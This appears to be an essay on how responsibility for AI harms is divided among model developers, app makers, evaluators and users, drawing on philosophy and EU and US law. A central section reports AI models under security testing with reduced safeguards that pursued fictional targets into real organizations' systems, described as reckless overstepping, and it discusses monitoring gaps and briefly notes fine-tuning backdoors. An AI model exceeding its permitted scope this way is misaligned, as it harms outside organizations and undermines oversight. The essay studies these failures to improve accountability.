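Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, and the medical app leaves the allergy out of its summary. A week later, another doctor reads the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, and she ends up in hospital. Several parties contributed. The base model tends to drop items from long lists, and its developer had documented this, but nobody at the app's developer read that page. The app's developer told the model to keep summaries to one page. The evaluation contractor tested only short visits. The hospital had asked for shorter summaries and never mentioned that its doctors had stopped keeping a separate allergy list. The first doctor only glanced at the summary before signing it.

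Nobody here meant any harm, unlike the thieves who stole LiteLLM's credentials, so there is no obvious culprit.

### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who was responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who had the task of preventing it, who has to answer for it, who deserves blame, or who has to pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several of these meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the example of a sea captain. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because that is his task. A storm may be responsible for the loss of his ship in the sense that it caused it, but a storm can't be blamed or made to pay.

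Each party's contribution was a cause if the second doctor would have seen the allergy without it. Being a cause is little reason for blame, since a hospital may reasonably ask for shorter summaries. The first doctor was responsible for checking the summary, but nobody was responsible for testing the app on long visits. A party is answerable if it owes an explanation to someone entitled to ask for one. The hospital owes the patient an explanation even if it did nothing wrong, and it can demand one from the app's developer. A person is to blame only if they knew of the danger, or were careless in not knowing, and had a real chance to act differently. A party may have to pay without meeting any of these conditions, as when an insurer pays for harm it did not cause.

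Blame also can't be divided among the parties the way a payment can. If the patient's treatment cost $20,000 and the app's developer pays $15,000, the others have only $5,000 left to pay. But if the developer and the contractor both knew that nobody had tested long visits, and each left the testing to the other, the fact that both were careless doesn't halve the blame each deserves.

### The problem of many hands

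The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the two usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. One holds the official at the top solely responsible, though that official may have known nothing about the matter. The other holds the group as a whole responsible, which makes it easy to forget the people who made the decisions. He preferred to ask whether each person's action or inaction helped cause the result, and whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

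Ignorance is hard to judge as an excuse in an AI supply chain because it is often genuine. The base model's developer can't see the hospital, which is beyond its accountability horizon. The app's developer didn't know about the dropped list items, but it could have found out by reading one page, so its excuse is much weaker.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where she counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies owning software while refusing liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software, the safety precautions around it, and the manufacturer's response to early reports were all faulty.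 Nissenbaum worried that people who can't find a single culprit will conclude that nobody is accountable. She also distinguished accountability from liability, because a company can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

### How engineers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought the guidelines' questions were beyond their power, skills or responsibility. They tended to see some of the work as belonging to the previous or next person in the chain.

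Developers who disclaim responsibility aren't necessarily evading it. Widder and Nafus trace these disclaimers partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Someone who writes a general tool for splitting text can't foresee every hospital that will use it. The app's engineers can just as honestly say that they don't know what is inside the tool. As a result, neither side looks for faults that depend on both the tool and the app.

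Widder and Nafus object that ethics checklists assume a view of the whole system that no engineer has. They prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people answer for what they can see from where they work and for their relations with those around them. By this standard, an engineer at the base model's developer wouldn't have to foresee the missing allergy, but would have to make sure that customers learned about the dropped list items, which takes more than a page of documentation. The interviews show how engineers think about their duties, but they don't measure the resulting harm or settle who should get a task that everyone sees as someone else's. There are at least four principles for assigning such a task.

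### Whoever has most control

The simplest principle assigns responsibility to the party with the most control:

1. It is fair to hold people to account only for what they could have changed.
2. The more a party can change, the more the outcome depends on its choices.
3. So the party with the most control should be responsible.

The principle is attractive because some upstream changes have effects that nobody downstream can undo, as Hopkins and colleagues showed. It would be strange to hold the app's developer responsible for a fault in weights it can't alter. Reed and colleagues note that regulators normally rely on the same link between control and responsibility, because they assume a firm controls the processes it uses.

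Holding the party with the most control responsible doesn't identify anyone until someone specifies what the control is over. The base model's developer controls the weights but not the product, while the app's developer can't change the weights but could withdraw the app immediately. The party with the most control may also know nothing about the danger. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only if the same party has knowledge and control at the same time.

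A defender can narrow the principle to control over whatever went wrong, and add that powerful parties can usually find out what they don't know. The base model's developer could have retrained its model to keep whole lists, but that might take months and break something else. The app's developer could have removed the one-page limit in a minute. If the limit caused the summary to omit the allergy, the narrowed principle makes the app's developer responsible. If the model would have omitted it from a summary of any length, the base model's developer is the better candidate.

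### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. A party that has to pay for accidents will prevent them if prevention costs less. So the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, regardless of who was at fault.

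Suppose allergies missing from the summaries cause $100,000 of harm a year. The app's developer could prevent this for $10,000 a year by adding a separate allergy field that the doctor has to confirm. The hospital could have someone compare every summary with its recording for $300,000 a year, and the base model's developer could retrain its model for $2 million. If the app's developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend the $10,000 and the harm will stop. If the hospital has to pay, it will let the harm continue because checking is more expensive, unless it thinks of paying the developer to add the field.

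Calabresi's approach doesn't start from fault, so it doesn't rule out putting the cost on the patient, who could have prevented the harm with almost no effort by mentioning her allergy again when she got the prescription. Most people would find that unfair. But the effort of preventing a harm includes finding out about the danger. The patient had no idea that anything was missing, and it would take a lot of time for all patients to repeat their whole medical histories at every prescription.

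In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by proposing to put the cost of an accident on the party best placed to compare it with the cost of prevention and to act on the result. That is probably the app's developer again, provided that it is told how often allergy information goes missing. Every party still has a reason to exaggerate what prevention would cost it, which weakens the test in practice.

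### Whoever knows the setting of use

Whether an omission is harmful depends on where people use the product. A chatbot that leaves carrots off a shopping list does little harm, but one that leaves out a patient's allergy can kill someone. The people closest to the setting can best tell which errors matter there, so under the principle they should be responsible for catching those errors. For the medical app, that means the hospital and its doctors.

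This tends to push responsibility towards people with little time and few means to prevent the harm. Suppose a doctor signs 25 summaries a day and one in 500 omits an allergy. She will see such an error about once every 20 working days, and after hundreds of correct summaries she may have come to think that checking is pointless. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

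The principle works better if those who know the setting also have a duty to tell others about it. The hospital could have required every summary to include all of the patient's allergies, and it could have told the app's developer that the separate allergy lists were gone. It did neither, so it bears real responsibility. The doctor does too, because checking was her task, but her signature makes her share look larger than it was.

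### All of them together

The last principle is that each party should answer to the injured patient for the whole harm, and the parties can settle the shares among themselves. The harm needed several contributions, and any division into percentages would be partly arbitrary, since even the app's developer can't say how much of the omission came from the base model and how much from its own prompt. The patient shouldn't have to work out the division.

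This suits the patient, who has probably never heard of the evaluation contractor. It also gives each party a reason to care how the others work, because each may have to pay for the others' mistakes.

But it can bring back the free riding that Varian described. Suppose a check costs $30,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm, and four parties expect to split any compensation equally. A party that pays for the check saves only $25,000 in compensation, so nobody pays for it. Thompson's complaint about collective responsibility also applies, because no particular person has to explain a decision when everyone is responsible for it.

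Both problems are smaller if the parties agree beforehand who does each check and that whoever skips one reimburses the others. A party that skips the $30,000 check then pays the full $100,000, if it has the money. In the allergy case, the parties hadn't assigned anyone to test long visits, so such an agreement would come too late to help them divide the bill.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, and give the other parties responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They reject putting the full burden on any one party, since it would then be liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when the four considerations point to different parties.

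### The security tests that reached real organizations

In 2026, that difficulty arose in security tests that one contractor ran for four large AI companies. Before releasing a model, such companies test how well it can break into computers. In a common kind of test, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The company often switches off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability, so protecting everyone else depends heavily on isolating the test environment.

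The contractor was Irregular, an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees, according to *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* in The Indian Express. In some of its tests, models had internet access they weren't supposed to have, and they entered real organizations' systems while looking for their fictional targets. In one scenario, the fictional company's name matched a real domain.

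| Company | When its models entered real systems | How the company found out | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | By searching its own records in July and August | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

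These incidents are easy to confuse with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) connects Irregular with that attack too, but OpenAI (2026) says the two are separate.

### Who had which task

Irregular built the test environments and chose the fictional names. Its customers supplied the models and decided which safeguards to switch off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but it doesn't explain what each side had believed.

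It is even less clear who was supposed to verify the isolation, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular says who had that task at the time. Anthropic says that, among other measures, it or Irregular could have carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests, which could have exposed the problem sooner. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

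Someone should also have been watching the tests. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He wrote on 2 September that Anthropic's reply hadn't addressed the question.

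Irregular gives a fair explanation of why monitoring was difficult. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools also raise alarms throughout such a test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 random records would have about a 10% chance of finding an incident, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

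But those figures apply only to the consequences of the fault. If the connection was open throughout a test, one attempt to load an outside web page from the test machine before the model started would probably have revealed it. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls hadn't been configured for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day.

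### How long it took to notice

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either. Anthropic told them and Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

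The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed until August. Anthropic found it in a set of records it hadn't searched, while collecting records for the independent evaluation organization METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from outside security testing, and found no further cases as serious as these.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison, although the institute had deliberately given its models internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute started an evaluation on 25 July, detected unusual data transfers through its security monitoring on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute was running both the test and the monitoring, and it knew the models could reach the internet, so it had good reason to watch their traffic. This is only one case, and monitoring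 didn't prevent the unauthorized actions, but detecting them after three days is much better than detecting them after three months.

### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic calls the central mistake a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Both descriptions could be true, but they divide the responsibility differently. If Irregular had clearly agreed to keep the tests offline and forgot a setting, the main failure was Irregular's, because it had the knowledge, control and duty needed to prevent the incidents. If each side had a different idea of what the other would provide, it was a coordination failure from the start. In either case, someone who could see both Anthropic's prompt and the open connection would have noticed that they contradicted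 each other.

The accounts also differ on the extent of the problem. Irregular says it came from a single evaluation scenario, and that its customers' later disclosures don't describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the matching name, which affected several customers.

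Irregular says that it published its report after all the relevant customers had commented publicly. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates the report to 14 August, five weeks before Google confirmed that its model had entered three companies' systems. Irregular had told Google about the problem in late July, so if that date is right, it is hard to see why Irregular didn't count Google as a relevant customer.

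Irregular and Anthropic also describe the instructions differently. Irregular stresses that the instructions gave the models the fictional target's addresses inside the test network, and that nothing told them to attack the real domain. Anthropic stresses that its prompt set no limits on where the models could look. Both can be accurate, because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere.

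Anthropic also changed its own account. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and said the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said about their beliefs. It now thinks that the models were biased in interpreting the evidence and reckless in pursuing their task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The change matters for assigning responsibility because only Anthropic could train the models, even though Irregular could set up the environment.

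### What the four principles say about it

Under the control principle, Irregular was responsible for the open connection, and each AI company was responsible for its model's behaviour. Each company also decided whether to run the test with reduced safeguards. So no single party had the most control over the whole failure.

Checking the connection was probably the easiest precaution. An AI company could have arranged a check too, but Irregular could protect all four customers' tests by checking routinely. Irregular also notes that the real domain lacked several common security practices. Its owner could perhaps have kept the models out easily, but an attacker that can't enter one system may try another. Closing the connection would have protected every outside organization.

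The relevant knowledge was divided too. Irregular knew the test environment best, while Anthropic knew more about its models and had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in public reports on earlier ones. Those findings were a reason to set explicit limits in the prompt and to ask how the environment would contain a model that ignored them.

The joint principle works best for the organizations whose systems the models entered. They had no part in the tests, so it would be unreasonable to make them find out whose setting or prompt was at fault. Anthropic comes close to this view in saying it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular describe notifying the affected organizations and working on repairs, but none mentions compensation.

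Anthropic also says it follows a blameless approach, in which investigators look for weaknesses in a process instead of someone to punish. This can make people more willing to admit mistakes. But investigators can say who had a task without blaming anyone, and the public accounts would be more useful if they included this information.

Google took a narrower view of whom it had to answer to, telling the three companies but making no public statement until The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents. According to The Irish Times, Google explained this by saying that the models hadn't damaged the companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped each time. Even if that is true, other customers of the same contractor could have learned from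 an earlier announcement, and the public had only Google's account to rely on afterwards.

A company may still have to answer for a failure that it can blame on a contractor. In a letter two days after Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorized tests with reduced safeguards.

### What changed afterwards

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and said it would recheck the fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting.

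Anthropic went further on 31 August, when it said it had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the environment. The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than only telling the model that it has no access. Continuous monitoring should alert a person and end any run in which the model goes beyond its limits.

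The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest security evaluations after its own incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated 1 October 2026, the institute says it has tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and can now resume most of the paused evaluations. On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for the senior leaders who authorize such tests. The guidance advises them to test emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

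Anthropic's July account left unclear who was supposed to verify isolation. Its new practices give that task to outside testers, but Anthropic may still be tempted to assume that the testers have done it. In July, the company also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. These will matter most when a small contractor has two or three days to finish thousands of simulations, as Irregular says it typically does.

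## How laws and contracts divide the duties

The safeguards that Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt bind only the testers that agree to them. A law can bind a company without its agreement, and can let an injured patient claim against firms she has no contract with. For the medical app, safety law mostly determines who must check the product before a doctor uses it, and liability law determines who must pay if it harms a patient. Contracts then largely determine who finally bears the cost.

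### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider is generally the organization that develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer is generally the one that uses it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that before selling a system the Act classes as high-risk, the provider has to assess and reduce the risks of that particular product, write detailed technical documentation and declare that the product meets the rules. The deployer manages the risks of using it, for instance by assigning competent people to oversee it.

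The medical app's developer would be the provider, and each hospital would be a deployer. Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful and use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model, so "deployer" can mean the app's developer in one document and the hospital in another.

The app may not be high-risk. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, such as sifting job applications, or if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and meets certain conditions. A tool that only turns speech into notes might meet neither test. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026), the system's intended purpose is generally decisive, and that purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its technical documents. If the provider promised safer prescribing in a leaflet, that could change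 the legal status of an app that its engineers had documented as a typing aid.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which covers the same draft guidelines, adds that human involvement doesn't affect the classification and that authorities would assess linked systems as a whole. So the developer couldn't avoid high-risk status by having a doctor sign each summary or by splitting the app into modules.

Suppose that the app does count as a high-risk medical device. Its developer still has time, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

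| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the base model's developer must already give information to companies that build on its model, but the app's developer doesn't yet have the high-risk duties it would need that information to meet.

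A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new base model would count as a significant change to the app's design. If it would, the app's developer could lose its exemption because of an update that it neither made nor heard about.

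Medical devices may not stay under these rules either. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which is mainly about medical devices, would also change the AI Act's list of regulated products. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, the app's developer would find its duties in medical device law instead.

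### When a customer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without developing anything. Under Article 25, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces as amended, this happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that sold the medical app to local clinics under its own brand would be in the first situation. One that retrained the app on its own notes might be in the second, and one that used a general chatbot to screen job applications would be in the third. A contract can allocate the duties differently only in the first situation.

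The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Hand-offs often leave these out, so the change is an improvement.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could easily put that sentence in its standard terms. A hospital that ignored it would have all of a provider's duties and no right to the company's help in meeting them. The exception makes sense for a company that wants to prevent such uses, since it shouldn't have to support what it forbids. It is harder to defend for a company that knows many hospitals use its chatbot this way and keeps selling to them.

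### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party whose product or service it uses in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Recital 88* in the Act's preamble, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers of testing and evaluation as well as training. So the medical app's developer would need such agreements with both its evaluation contractor and the base model's developer.

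The original Act didn't mention AI models in this rule. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text adds "AI model" to the list. But *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, interprets the existing word "components" as including models, so the addition may have clarified the duty more than extended it.

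More importantly, authorities will be able to fine "providers and operators" that breach these duties. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorized representative, importer or distributor. An evaluation contractor or hosting provider may be none of these, so it is unclear whether an authority could fine it for refusing to sign an agreement or for signing one with very little in it.

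The agreement may also include little about changes. The explicit duty to disclose known failure modes applies to an original provider when someone else has turned its system into a high-risk one. With an ordinary supplier, the parties have to decide which information is necessary. The app's developer could argue that this includes advance notice of every model update, but that isn't explicit in the Act, and a small company might struggle to get a large one to agree. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary standard contract terms, which would help.

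The rule exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models, even open ones. The volunteers and companies behind vLLM, the serving program that dropped the marker from Kimi's prompts, would therefore owe hosts no such agreement. The exemption is reasonable, because few people would publish free software if every medical customer could demand paperwork from them. But when a fault arises between an open model and an open serving program, there may be no agreement covering the serving program's side.

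CERRE notes that AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. The agreements also do little about the accountability horizon. The app's developer can sign one with the base model's developer and with the hospital that supplies its transcripts, but it can hardly do so with the contractor that typed up the hospital's recordings if it has never heard of that contractor.

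### What the base model's developer owes

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. The developer has to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This includes the tasks the model is for, how it works with other software, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and, where relevant, the type and origin of its training data. The developer also has to keep this information up to date. Most free, open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

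The duty helps the app's developer but doesn't extend to hospitals, which don't build on the model themselves. If the base model tends to drop items from long lists, its developer should probably tell the app's developer, but a doctor will learn of it only if the app's developer passes that on. Keeping documents up to date also doesn't mean warning customers before a change. A developer could update the model on Monday and the documentation on Tuesday, and a doctor could get a faulty summary in between.

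Article 53 applies to the model's "provider", and guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 explain who that is. If a company develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository, the company is the provider, not the repository's host. If a company has another firm develop the model but releases it under its own name, the company releasing it is the provider.

A licence can shift the role of provider from a model's developer to a downstream company. A developer may clearly exclude any distribution or use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission considers that company to be the model's provider, so it would have to document training that the developer carried out.

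### How much change makes a new provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model if the change is significant. Article 25 sets a separate test for finished systems. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the Commission assumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) and a third of $10^{23}$ for other models.

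The medical app's developer is far below this threshold. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the base model's developer used 15 trillion tokens, the app's developer would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Thirty thousand transcripts of 1,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, so it would need about 170,000 times as much text.

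The fallback threshold can be much stricter. Suppose the original training took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which puts the ordinary threshold at $3 \times 10^{24}$. A company that can't find out the original figure has to use a threshold of about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, 90 times lower. So two companies could make the same modification, and only the one that knew less about the original model would become a provider.

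The computing used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a small number of poisoned fine-tuning examples was enough to create a backdoor. A host that quantizes a model can change its answers with almost no training. Neither change would come close to the threshold of a third of the original computing. But a much lower threshold would impose a model provider's duties on thousands of small firms that know very little about the model's training, and their documentation probably wouldn't help anyone.

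Even above the threshold, a company generally has to document only its own modification, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). But if the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Orrick explains that any further training by the original developer, by contrast, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. The developer therefore can't treat an update as a new product and let the old documentation go out of date. But a customer can't tell from an update's legal status how much the model's behaviour has changed.

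The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also covers the division of work inside one company, with a commitment on who manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule seems useful, because some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 but no power to stop the launch. The commitment is aimed at large-scale risks, though, so a developer could follow it faithfully without putting anyone in charge of problems such as missing allergies.

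### Who pays the injured patient in the EU

The AI Act is mostly about preventing harm. Compensation for injuries comes largely from product liability law, which the EU has rewritten. The new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left some doubt about whether software was a product.

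The new directive counts software, including AI systems that people use over a network, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She can claim for physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but a hospital can't use the directive to recover its own business losses.

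Under the directive, when several companies make a product, the maker of the whole product is liable, and so is the maker of any defective component that made it defective. A base model would probably count as a component, even if the app reaches it through a network. A component's maker can avoid liability if the defect resulted from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. If the allergy was left out only because the app's developer had imposed a one-page limit, the base model's developer would have a good defence.

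Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect. A maker that keeps control of its software through updates remains liable for defects the updates introduce. This second rule matters a great deal for products built on models that change during use.

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose her losses are €200,000 and the app's developer has gone bankrupt. She can still claim the whole sum from the base model's developer, but only if the base model was defective. It isn't at all clear that it was, because a general model that sometimes drops items from long lists, and whose documentation warns of this, may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. If a court took that view, she would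 have to claim against the hospital under ordinary medical negligence law.

The patient also gets some help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The companies then have a reason to find out which of them caused the fault. They could still argue that a wrong summary is mere information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. That argument seems weak for an app whose purpose is to produce summaries, but courts will have to decide.

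The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that a defendant's carelessness had led to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless hospital, or for a purely financial loss, therefore still depend on each country's own law.

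### Responsibility in American law

The United States has no federal law that divides liability in this way, so most claims depend on state law. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 doesn't divide responsibility among the companies. Each can still argue that its part didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. If a patient in California sued over the missing allergy, the app's developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it could blame the company that trained the model.

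Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind a chatbot app, and Google after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly taken a substantial part in building its models into the app.

The reasoning suggests that a model developer faces more legal risk if it helps a customer integrate its model than if it only sells access. That could discourage the cooperation that prevents faults between components, although a developer that helps is also more likely to find them. The companies agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided how much responsibility each company bore. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it gives little indication of who would win at trial.

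A related dispute is over how application developers and their customers divide liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so Workday could be liable as their agent. If other courts accept this theory, software companies won't always be able to leave responsibility with their customers.

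### What the contracts say

Between businesses, much depends on the contract. In their standard 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither guaranteed that any particular answer would be accurate, and both left customers to judge whether the output suited their purpose. Both limited most other liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year, and Amazon's standard cloud agreement contained a similar limit. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a small app developer usually has to accept the standard ones.

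Suppose the medical app's developer pays $60,000 a year for access to the base model. A change to the model causes $900,000 of harm, and the app's developer has to compensate the patients. Even if the model developer was entirely at fault, the app's developer could recover at most $60,000 from it.

The cap also reduces the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the model's developer could run a $50,000 test that would lower the chance of this harm by 10 percentage points. The test would save $90,000 on average, so it's worth doing, but with the cap it would save the developer only $6,000. If the same fault threatened 20 such customers, the test would save the developer $120,000 and pay for itself. So a cap leaves suppliers some reason to look for faults that affect many customers at once, but hardly any to look for faults that affect just one.

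Model developers can reasonably reply that a supplier earning $60,000 from a customer can't insure every patient whom that customer's product might injure. If the yearly chance of the $900,000 loss is 10%, covering it would cost $90,000 a year, more than the fee. The supplier would have to raise its price or refuse medical customers. It also can't see how carefully the app's developer works, and full cover might make that developer less careful. These reasons justify some limit on liability, but not one that is equally low whether the supplier took every precaution or changed the model without telling anyone.

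Under the new directive, companies can't limit what they owe an injured person, such as a patient, by capping liability in their contracts with each other. They can still largely decide among themselves who finally pays. The directive lets a product's maker give up its right to recover money from a very small or small software supplier. It's less clear what happens when a large supplier has capped its liability to a small customer, and this will probably depend on national contract law.

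Another gap is that customers aren't always told about changes. The three months' notice that OpenAI gave before retiring two chat models doesn't help a customer whose alias moves to a new model, or whose host replaces its serving software overnight. The app's developer would want a clause promising notice of any change that could affect answers, time to test it, and a way to keep the old version in the meantime. A hosting provider might refuse, because it changes its software constantly and can't predict which changes will matter to a hospital.

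### Where the cloud company's duties end

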